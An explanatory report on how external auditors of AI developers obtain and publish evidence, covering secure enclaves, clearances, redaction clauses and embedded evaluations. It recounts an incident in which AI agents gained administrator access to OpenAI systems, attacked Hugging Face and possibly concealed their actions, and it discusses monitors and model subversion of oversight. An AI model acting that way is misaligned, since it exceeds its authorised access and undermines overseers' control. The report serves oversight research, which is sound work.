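Companies planning a merger use clean rooms for information they should not share as competitors, such as prices and customer lists. A clean room is an isolated physical or digital space where all access is logged and nobody may remove material. A small team analyses both companies' data there and passes on only agreed findings. This is a good model for an auditor that works for several AI developers. Each developer would have its own room and audit team, and the teams would share methods but not files.

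### Secure enclaves, step by step

On-site work protects the developer's secrets but not the auditor's, because the developer can read any test questions the auditor types into a company laptop. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) found that methods for secure evaluation rarely consider the evaluator's privacy.

A secure enclave can protect both sides. Its processor encrypts everything in memory with a temporary key that never leaves the chip, so even the operator of the machine can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a developer and an evaluator can use one:

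1. The developer prepares the model and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares the test questions and any code for scoring. They can exchange mock versions first, to make sure that the two sets of code work together.
2. One side starts the enclave, usually on a cloud provider's computers. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. The chip takes a hash of each layer of software as it loads, and signs the hashes with a key that derives from secrets burned into the chip at the factory. Each side checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. This is hardware attestation, which is unrelated to a developer's formal statement of fact.
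4. Both sides upload their code and secret files through encrypted connections. Either may hide parts of its code if a tool confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
5. Both sides review the code, and nothing runs until both approve it.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the agreed result to the agreed recipient. It then shuts down, which destroys the memory key.

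The nonprofit OpenMined makes PySyft, the software that manages these steps. OpenMined first tried them in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute), using stand-ins for real secrets. The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the test data was five rows of a public biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, report that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds of that. Writing and approving the computation took the rest, and would presumably take much longer with real secrets and company lawyers.

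The sealed environment that Isaac and colleagues piloted in 2026 was an enclave of this kind, but this time both sides had real secrets to protect. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with MLCommons prompts that no model had processed before, about topics including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. As agreed, AVERI received the model's answers, which it decrypted and marked itself. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts on harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to Trask, Messing and colleagues, the encryption adds less than 5% to the computing cost, and the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

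### What an enclave does not prove

AVERI could not inspect all the code in the pilot because some of the software that runs Gemini uses Google's proprietary methods, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knew about this limit and accepted it. The source code for the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders can't rebuild the system and get the same hash because each build includes private signing keys. They have to trust the build process to know that the running system matches the public code.

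Google also signed and verified the hardware attestation. An enclave protects its users only if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude against them. Here the cloud provider also owned the model, so the evaluators had to trust the company they were testing at several points. Using another company's cloud would separate these roles, but a developer may hesitate to send its weights there.

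The hashes cover only the software that the chip measures. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits of an enclave system at WhatsApp, which Meta owns. The firm found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. The system loaded some configuration files after the measurement, so a malicious insider at Meta could have used them to run harmful code without changing the hash.

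The pilot's setup also limits the size of the model, because it used a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes for its weights alone, or at least 13 such chips. The 2024 team warned that when many chips work together, the timing of their messages could reveal details of the model.

Even a flawless enclave proves only that the approved code ran on the files the two sides supplied. The developer could supply a model or dataset that its staff do not use, so the auditor still has to compare hashes with the cluster log. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a project with EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, to let outsiders test a non-public training dataset without revealing its contents. An auditor could use this method to search the invented developer's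 scoring code for forbidden rewards, but the search would not show whether the developer had left out a file. An enclave also could not establish when the officer signed, unless the auditor had independent reason to trust the dates in the files.

### Company vetting and government clearance

Before an auditor enters the building, the developer will probably want to check who they are, where they have worked and who pays them. This company vetting is different from a security clearance, which is a government's permission for a named person to see classified information.

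| | Company vetting | Security clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The developer, perhaps with a screening firm | A government agency |
| What it opens | The company's own secrets | Classified information that the holder needs for a task |
| Who can get it | Anyone the company agrees to consider | In the US, normally citizens with a government agency or cleared contractor as sponsor |
| Usual time | Days or weeks | Months, sometimes more than a year |
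| Main danger for an audit | The company rejects a critic and calls it a security decision | The government controls who can do the work and may review what they write |

A government security clearance doesn't automatically give an official the right to read a company's training code, and a company can't authorise an auditor to read state secrets.

Vetting needs limits because it lets the company veto individual auditors. States have a similar veto over IAEA inspectors, partly to protect industrial secrets, but the agency's board can review repeated refusals that impede inspections. A developer could agree to a short list of grounds for refusal, such as a recent job with a rival or a conviction for theft. It would give its reasons to the audit organisation, and an outside arbitrator could settle disputes. The two sides should finish vetting well before the audit, especially if they want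 to allow unannounced visits.

### When an audit needs a clearance

Auditors don't need a security clearance for most compliance audits. Approval emails, test logs and board minutes may be extremely valuable commercially, but that does not make them classified. Auditors need a clearance when the evidence includes government secrets, such as the design of nuclear weapons, intelligence about another state's biological weapons programme, or software flaws that an intelligence agency has found and kept secret.

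Nuclear weapons are the hardest case. US law treats information about their design as restricted from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out, and the same could apply to a model's answer. An evaluator who drew out a weapon design might hold a transcript that neither the evaluator nor the company may lawfully keep. Outsiders should therefore leave such tests to cleared specialists.

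Those specialists mostly work for defence and intelligence agencies, government laboratories and their contractors. Developers that do classified work for governments also need some cleared staff. The number of independent AI auditors who hold a clearance is not public.

Government institutes fill part of the gap. The UK's AI Security Institute writes that state evaluators can use information unavailable to others when they assess national security risks. The Frontier Model Forum also sees a role for outside assessors in classified areas, where a developer may lack the data or expertise. In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks. It also gave the company a list of warning signs in a form that Anthropic's engineers could see, which the two used to build a filter for dangerous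 nuclear conversations.

These arrangements are not compliance audits. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI that helps governments understand risks and companies strengthen their systems. An institute that depends on a company's goodwill may be reluctant to accuse it of breaking a promise, and may never have looked at its approval records.

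### What an auditor without a clearance can verify

Suppose the invented developer's cyber threshold depends partly on a classified test that a government laboratory runs. An auditor without a clearance can't see the test or check how the laboratory scored it. But the laboratory could sign an unclassified statement giving the model's hash, the date, the test version and whether the model crossed the threshold.

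From that statement, the auditor can check whether the laboratory tested the model that staff later used, whether the officer had the result before signing, and whether the company applied the safeguards that the result required. The auditor can also attack safeguard S with publicly known methods. If S fails, the auditor has shown that it is weak without using a classified attack, but a secret method might still defeat S even if it withstands the public ones.

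Public tests can also sometimes show that the framework applies. If it applies whenever a model scores above 40 on either the public or the classified test, a public score of 52 is enough. If the public score is 35, the answer depends on the classified test, and the auditor should state that this part of the conclusion relies on the laboratory.

If only some members of an audit team have security clearances, a cleared member can read the classified results and tell the others only whether those results support the company's claim, if the government permits even that. The cleared member should come from the audit organisation, because a cleared employee of the developer would be checking their own employer.

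### Fewer auditors and slower reports

Requiring every auditor to hold a clearance would be a mistake. Suppose 60 people outside government are qualified to audit a frontier developer, half of them are US citizens, and a third of those citizens obtain a clearance. Only ten people would be eligible, but five developers that each need a team of three would require 15. Illness and conflicts of interest would reduce the number available further. The rule would also exclude most foreign specialists, since a British clearance, for example, does not by itself give access to American secrets.

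Such a rule would also give the government a veto over auditors. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a federal employment board could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance. An auditor who loses a clearance after criticising a developer may therefore have little chance of proving that the criticism was the reason. This is especially concerning when the government is a major customer of the developer.

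A clearance can also limit what its holder may publish. People with access to some kinds of intelligence must submit related writing for government review, even after they leave the job. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his profits, although the government had conceded for the purposes of the case that the book revealed no classified information. An auditor under the same duty might have to wait weeks or months to publish a finding about an urgent danger.

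Governments and developers can reduce these problems by requiring clearances only for the questions that need them. Auditors without clearances could then write the main report from company records, interviews and unclassified tests, while a cleared colleague writes a separate annex for officials. If the uncleared auditors never see the annex or its sources, they do not have to submit their writing for review, as cleared people do.

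## Confidentiality agreements and control over publication

Auditors with a security clearance may need a government's permission to publish, and a confidentiality agreement may require other auditors to get the developer's permission. Auditors have to sign such an agreement before seeing internal files because the developer's trade-secret protection depends on it. The same agreement usually determines who controls the report, and loose drafting can give the developer influence over the auditor's conclusions.

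### Seven clauses

| Clause | Wording that protects secrets | Wording that lets the company control the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: what counts as confidential | A list, such as training methods, architecture and customer data | "Any non-public information", including the auditor's own analysis |
| Permitted use | The audit, and any later defence of its findings | Only the preparation of a private report |
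| Pre-publication review | The company has ten working days to comment, then the auditor may publish | The company has no deadline |
| Redaction right | The company may remove listed secrets, and the report marks each cut | The company may remove anything, without a mark |
| Approval right | None | Nothing appears until the company agrees |
| Exit | The auditor may disclose that the audit began and who ended it | The company may withdraw silently |
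| Notice to authorities | The auditor may report suspected violations and urgent dangers | The auditor may speak to officials only under legal compulsion |

The scope clause matters most because several other clauses depend on it. Commercial agreements often cover everything non-public that one side learns from the other, and any notes or analysis based on it. That suits two companies discussing a merger, but in an audit it makes the auditor's own findings confidential, because they are based on the company's files.

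Suppose the auditor of the invented developer drafts this finding: "At 19:20 on 3 March a researcher loaded the checkpoint on 512 chips, almost 19 hours before the officer approved it. The company broke its commitment."

The company might answer that the researcher reserved 512 chips but used only 64. The auditor would check this in the cluster log and correct the number if the company is right. The company might also ask to remove the number because a rival could use it to estimate the size of the model. Readers would lose a detail but still learn about the breach. With a right to approve the report, however, the company could block publication until the auditor replaced the verdict in the second sentence with "The company's sign-off process is maturing," even though this change would protect no secret.

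A broad redaction right can do the same damage. A company that may remove any non-public information can remove the time of the load and the fact that the load came before the approval, leaving only "We examined the sign-off process." Before signing, an auditor should assume that the company will use every right it has, and ask whether the report could still state that the company broke its commitment.

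For its Frontier Risk Report, METR let the companies approve the release of non-public evidence, but not the text itself. This lets an auditor publish a conclusion the company dislikes, though perhaps without the evidence that would convince a sceptic.

The permitted-use clause should let the auditor defend its findings afterwards. Otherwise the company could publicly dispute the report while the auditor had no right to cite the evidence. Internal rules help an auditor meet its confidentiality obligations. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a codename.

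A standard confidentiality agreement lets the auditor disclose information only when a court or law requires it, usually after warning the company. An auditor who wants to tell California's attorney general about a suspected breach of SB 53 therefore needs a separate clause allowing it. US securities rules forbid using a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from reporting a possible securities violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but violating a safety framework is not necessarily a securities violation. The separate clause should name the authorities the auditor may contact and should not require the auditor to warn the company first, since a warning gives people time to delete records.

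### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, published on 26 August 2026, shows how such terms work in practice. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They took no payment from OpenAI. They spent six days on site, of which only the first two, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July, had been planned. METR records that OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August and again for 15 and 16 August.

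The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196 transcripts selected by a simpler and broader search. Some overlapped with the first set, so the total was about 1,300. OpenAI also raised their rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then to 400 million. The investigators had free API credits worth roughly $400,000, which they used mostly to have AI agents read transcripts that were too long for three people to read. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

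The agreement limited the work to seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal what they did. Six of the questions closely matched ones METR had published. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

OpenAI also set the dates. It said that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, the start date, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July, the end date. The transcripts supported the end date, but the agreement did not allow the investigators to check the reason for the start date. It also excluded the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July.

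Other exclusions matter more for compliance. The investigators agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, how OpenAI had run its own inquiry or what it planned to fix. A compliance audit would probably start with these subjects. The investigators could therefore answer all seven questions correctly without determining whether OpenAI had broken a commitment.

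The investigators could not query the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This may well have been a sensible precaution, but it ruled out experiments on whether the model would behave the same way under different conditions, such as a different instruction. The investigators also could not retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves, although OpenAI supplied further datasets when they asked.

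OpenAI agreed at the start that the report could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. In a few places they were unsure what the model had meant, so readers have to rely on a guess that they cannot check against the original text. OpenAI also removed some numbers and some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

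### What the redaction statement covers

METR's report opens by stating that, except where the text notes a cut, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This means that the report mentions every cut METR considered important, not that OpenAI made no such cuts. METR and OpenAI tried to agree on wording to describe each of them. If they had failed to agree on one, METR would have used the opening statement to warn readers.

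"Important" here means important for answering the seven questions. Suppose OpenAI had removed a sentence showing that a manager ignored an earlier warning. That sentence might have been irrelevant to how the agents reasoned, so the statement could have stayed the same. But the removed sentence could have been the main finding for an auditor checking OpenAI's conduct.

A redaction statement also doesn't show whether investigators received all the evidence. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, but METR also checked how complete they were. The investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. Compliance auditors could use the same method to test whether a set of approval emails is complete.

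The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. In a footnote, METR again mentions its need for good relations with companies, and adds that it knew the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, although METR stands by its substantive claims.

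This candid admission shows that the redaction statement covers what OpenAI removed but not anything METR chose to soften. METR may have used a gentler adjective or moved a finding from the summary to a page deep in the report, and readers can't tell whether it did. An auditor could reduce this doubt by keeping every draft and letting an independent person compare the first with the last.

Critics objected mainly to the terms. They argued that OpenAI had broad editorial control and could punish an unwelcome report by withholding future access, credits or invitations, while claiming credit publicly for an independent investigation. They also disliked the narrow range of dates and the use of an OpenAI model to read transcripts, since agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. One critic wanted access on the scale of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates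 aircraft accidents and can subpoena evidence. The companies involved don't write the board's conclusions.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. SE Gyges also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A financial auditor with such ties might have to withdraw.

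Defenders reply that OpenAI let outsiders in while its own inquiry was still under way, twice extended their visit and shared over a thousand transcripts. Without the outsiders, the public would have had only the company's account. METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent for investigating such incidents. The defenders have the better case on the report itself, whose findings are detailed and often embarrassing to OpenAI. But OpenAI had the right to remove much more than it apparently did, and another company with the same contract might use that right.

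### The dispute in October 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

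Until at least 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what outside evaluators published, according to the Reuters story summarized in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). One of the story's sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish. It said it kept a right to review and sign off reports by new organisations while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could disclose that it had made large cuts.

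Anthropic's answer confirms part of the story. An evaluator's inexperience is a good reason to check its facts, but a right to approve the report goes well beyond fact-checking. A new organisation also finds it hard to refuse that right, because it has no earlier work to show other clients. OpenAI's answer fits the terms it gave METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI did not specify who decides what is confidential, but in August it made that decision itself.

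Stan and Radar Digital give conflicting accounts of the contracts that Reuters saw. Stan describes a contract that lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent, while Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) describes contracts that forbid this.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced narrower terms for METR. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

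These terms are much better than OpenAI's in August, but METR described different ones three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), both published on 5 November, record that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The work may have fallen under an earlier agreement. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce is similarly broad. Until a company publishes the contract, outsiders should put more weight on the terms an evaluator reports after the work than on those the company announces before it.

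### Stating whether the cuts matter

The easiest remedy for a broad redaction right is to let the auditor state whether the missing material matters. METR has done this in several ways. After its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato, a METR staff member, listed the cuts in reply to a reader's question. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR reserved a "qualified" statement for highly relevant cuts and acknowledged that judging relevance is subjective.

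| Report | What the company removed | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, 2025 (OpenAI) | Details of a checklist of assurances, longer extracts of reasoning, background on an interim report | The cuts did not affect the conclusions |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 (four companies) | Non-public facts, including some supporting detail | It would flag only cuts highly relevant to its conclusions |
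| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 (OpenAI) | Most of the raw reasoning quoted in the private report, training details, some numbers | The text notes every important cut |
| Research acceleration, November 2026 (Anthropic) | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | The report describes every important cut |

The November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research is the hardest test of this remedy. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence for them to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some cuts hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. Much of the missing evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently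 if they had been able to see it.

The statement was still useful because readers could see from it that they were relying largely on METR's word for the conclusions. Without it, they might have assumed that all the evidence had been published.

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report shows how much an omission can matter. The public version stated that AI made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public.

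The words "roughly two" would probably have been of little use to a rival, but they could have mattered to readers. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A reader who saw only "not yet" would have had less reason to ask whether they had crossed it.

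A compliance auditor can be more precise by making a separate statement for each commitment. The statement about the sign-off might read: "The company removed the time of first use. Without it, the published evidence does not support our finding of a breach." If the company removed only the number of chips, the auditor could write that the published evidence is enough to support the finding. A cut is material if a reasonable reader who saw the missing passage might change their mind about whether the company kept the commitment. This standard is stricter than asking whether the cut changed the auditor's conclusion, because the auditor has already seen the passage.

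### A full copy for a board or regulator

Readers who cannot see the evidence may be satisfied to know that someone with the power to act on it can see it. Anthropic has let METR, an outside organization, compare the redacted and unredacted versions of its reports. It supplied both drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In 2026 it shared the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) discussed the redactions in its review of the public version.

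An audit report could go to a second reader in the same way. The auditor should send that reader the full text when it sends the company the draft for comment. If the auditor waits until it and the company have agreed on cuts, the second reader may get the report months late, or with the awkward passages already toned down.

The company's board is the easiest recipient to arrange for an auditor's findings. Directors can order the company to fix a breach, and they can't later claim they weren't told about it. But they owe duties to the company and may have approved the launch that led to the breach.

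A regulator has no such conflict. MINT Research notes that from 2028, large developers in Illinois will have to publish summaries of their audits. An official with the full report could check whether the summary is fair. According to the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR has also suggested tiered disclosure of risk information, in which government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries would see more than the public.

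The copy may go unread, because a state office with two technical employees may not have time for a 300-page report. The auditor can help by attaching a list of the cuts, with a sentence on why each one matters. At ten minutes each, an official could review 40 cuts in a day. The agreement should also let the official ask the auditor questions without the company present. Even then, the public has to trust that the official would act, and a state that wants to attract AI companies may prefer to stay quiet.

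### An outside arbiter

An arbiter could settle disputes before publication. The company would mark each passage it wants to remove and name the category of secret, and the auditor could contest any mark. For each contested passage, the arbiter would decide whether it belongs to that category and whether the auditor could state the finding without it. In the draft finding about the sign-off, the arbiter would probably let the company remove the number of chips but not the time of the load. The arbiter could not change the verdict.

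Disputes over what an auditor may publish need to be settled by someone who understands frontier AI, is independent of both the developer and the auditor, and has signed a confidentiality agreement. Few people qualify, and each one consulted is another person who knows the confidential information. The developer and auditor could choose a panel of two or three before the audit begins and show its members only the contested passages, with a page of context.

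A greater weakness is that an auditor who wants to be invited back may be slow to contest cuts, as METR was in the Frontier Risk Report. The arbiter should therefore also review a random sample of uncontested cuts. If 4 of 40 uncontested cuts are unjustified and the arbiter reviews 10, it has about a 70% chance of finding at least one of the 4. The company would know about these reviews when it marks the draft, and the auditor would not have to raise the dispute.

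Deadlines matter as much as the choice of arbiter, because a company can benefit from delay if the disputed finding concerns a model it will soon replace. The agreement could give the arbiter five working days to rule. If no decision comes by then, the auditor would publish without the disputed passage, mark where it was removed and state that the auditor contests the removal. If the arbiter later rules against the company, the auditor would restore the passage.

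## Evaluators working inside developers

An arbiter can restore a finding that a company wanted to remove, but cannot add one that the auditor lacked the access to make. Embedded assessments aim to provide that access by having outsiders work inside the developer with its systems, staff and documents. GovAI focuses on work in the company's offices, although evaluators could in theory work elsewhere with a remote employee's permissions. Working on site is not enough, because an evaluator who can only query a finished model still has black-box access.

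### Which employee sets the standard

Employee-level access means permissions comparable to those of staff who do similar risk work inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) uses a looser phrase, "access comparable to an employee's". Employees' permissions vary, so an evaluator's access depends largely on which employees the contract uses for comparison. GovAI suggests staff who conduct similar risk assessments, or senior alignment researchers, who study whether models behave as their developers intend. For tests of a particular system, it also suggests the team responsible for that system.

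Permissions vary between companies, but a typical division might look like this:

| Employee | Can probably open | Probably cannot open |
|---|---|---|
| Senior alignment researcher | Checkpoints, training data, raw chain of thought | Approval emails, board minutes, other people's account activity |
| Risk assessor | Test results, safety cases, draft risk reports | Cluster logs, colleagues' messages |
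| Security investigator | Cluster logs, account activity, some messages | Training methods, unpublished test results |
| Internal auditor | Approvals, policies, minutes | Model internals |

With a senior alignment researcher's permissions, the auditor of the invented developer could test safeguard S thoroughly without ever seeing the officer's approval or the cluster log. To check the sign-off, the auditor would do better with an internal auditor's permissions and a security investigator's view of the log. The contract should list the systems the auditor may open as well as the job title whose permissions the auditor receives. Otherwise the company could later restrict what its own risk assessors may open, which would also reduce the auditor's access.

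### How long, how often and what follows a refusal

GovAI compares three lengths of assessment and four ways of timing it. Companies can combine several of these, for example by reviewing every quarter and after any serious incident.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed period | Both sides can plan staff and costs | Evaluators may run out of time to pursue a surprise |
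| Flexible period | Work continues until evaluators have answered the agreed questions | The two sides may disagree about when the evidence is sufficient |
| Continuous presence | Evaluators see changes as they happen | It ties up scarce staff, and evaluators may grow close to the company |
| Ad hoc timing | Easy to arrange, which suits pilots | The company may invite outsiders only when it expects good news |
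| Periodic timing | Evaluators can check whether earlier faults persist | Staff can prepare for a known date |
| Timing by event | Scrutiny comes when the risk has changed | Evaluators usually learn of the event only if the company reports it |
| Unannounced visits | Evaluators see ordinary conditions | Vetting, laptops and supervision are hard to arrange at short notice |

GovAI recommends continuous presence, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Its main reason is that developers keep deploying new models internally, giving the models more tools and changing how they are monitored, so the findings of a three-week review soon go out of date. Evaluators who stay don't have to learn the systems again for each review. They can also start investigating an incident at once, and test months later whether a fix still works. The meat industry, like nuclear power, has inspectors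 who stay. In the United States, meat plants can't slaughter animals for food unless a federal inspector is present.

This argument is strongest for safeguards that change, because a test of S in March provides little information about the version running in June. It is weaker for the sign-off, because a team that visits for two weeks each quarter can use a good log to check approvals and model loads for the whole year. Continuous presence would still help with evidence that disappears, such as chat messages the company soon deletes or an engineer's memory of why a launch could not wait.

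Event-based reviews would suit the hypothetical commitment well if the testing system automatically alerted the evaluator whenever a checkpoint scored above the cyber threshold. Nobody at the company would then have to decide whether the event was worth reporting.

GovAI expects a developer that refuses a request to give a reason. The reason is useful if it lets the evaluator propose a workaround. For example, if the developer says that a log contains customer names, the evaluator can ask for a copy with the names removed, but an evaluator who hears only that "legal has concerns" has nothing to propose.

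GovAI also describes where evaluators can take a serious finding. They may have no designated channel, or they may be able to take it to a senior employee responsible for safety, to the board or another oversight body, or to a government. GovAI recommends making the senior employee formally accountable for the response, and sending serious or unresolved concerns to a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board. The developer would then publish which recommendations it intends to adopt and report on its progress. As the practice matures, GovAI wants the most serious unresolved cases to go to government bodies.

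In compliance work, an evaluator who finds a breach should be able to go directly to the board, because the senior employee responsible for safety may be the officer who signed late. The agreement should also require an answer to urgent warnings within a day or so, because a quarterly report would come too late if an unapproved model were already running.

### From a pilot to the September pledges

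In a three-week exercise at Anthropic in March 2026, METR found previously unknown faults in the company's monitoring of its internal agents. GovAI counts it as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. It was a one-off, with a follow-up only tentatively planned. The exercise showed that outsiders could find faults in a live safeguard. METR's account does not mention any test of what happened after the monitors raised an alarm, so the exercise did not show whether Anthropic's staff would have acted on a warning in time. METR and Redwood Research carried out an investigation at OpenAI that summer.

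In September the heads of both companies promised more access. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving an outside review team "ongoing access", with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk assessment teams. According to Mowshowitz, Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Altman as promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support.

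Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. This is a much smaller promise, since a company could meet its literal terms by hiring an evaluator who only queries finished models.

Evaluators responded with their own conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter endorsed embedded assessments but set minimum conditions for their credibility, including the limit on evaluators' other business with frontier developers. Apollo Research warned on 30 September that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions about development. A contract can specify access and resources, but it becomes clear only afterwards whether a company changes its plans because of a finding, which is a good reason for GovAI's published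 follow-up.

### What Anthropic has done since

On 18 September Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate AI models. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation.

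The arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is closer to what Amodei had described. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. According to Сизов, their tools roughly match those of Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This encouragement is important because an engineer who has to ask permission before answering a question often won't bother. Anthropic also named SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, as an evaluator, and said it was in early discussions with Hugging Face and others.

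METR has since published little about how these terms work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explained in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, dated 20 October, that they had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

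The larger study, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, also began before the pledge. It ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic. The team interviewed roughly 15 employees and reviewed internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Because Anthropic could still redact any non-public information from that study, the narrower redaction right it announced in October has not yet been tested publicly.

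### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI announced embedded assessments by four organisations. Mowshowitz quotes the announcement at length, and Apollo Research and Transluce published their own accounts.

| Assessor | Subject | Staff and time | Main access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, researchers |
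| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Interpretability researchers, who study how models work inside | Model internals |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, then its monitors | Two assessments, the one of monitors agreed only provisionally | Checkpoints, records of training and test runs, monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety-case documents |

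METR has the most freedom within its subject. It can set its own priorities for the chosen training run and revise its searches and experiments as it goes. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Such work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it does little to hold OpenAI to account.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes access under "scoped rules" and an investigation of subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors aligned and under control. The team will assess four claims:

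1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

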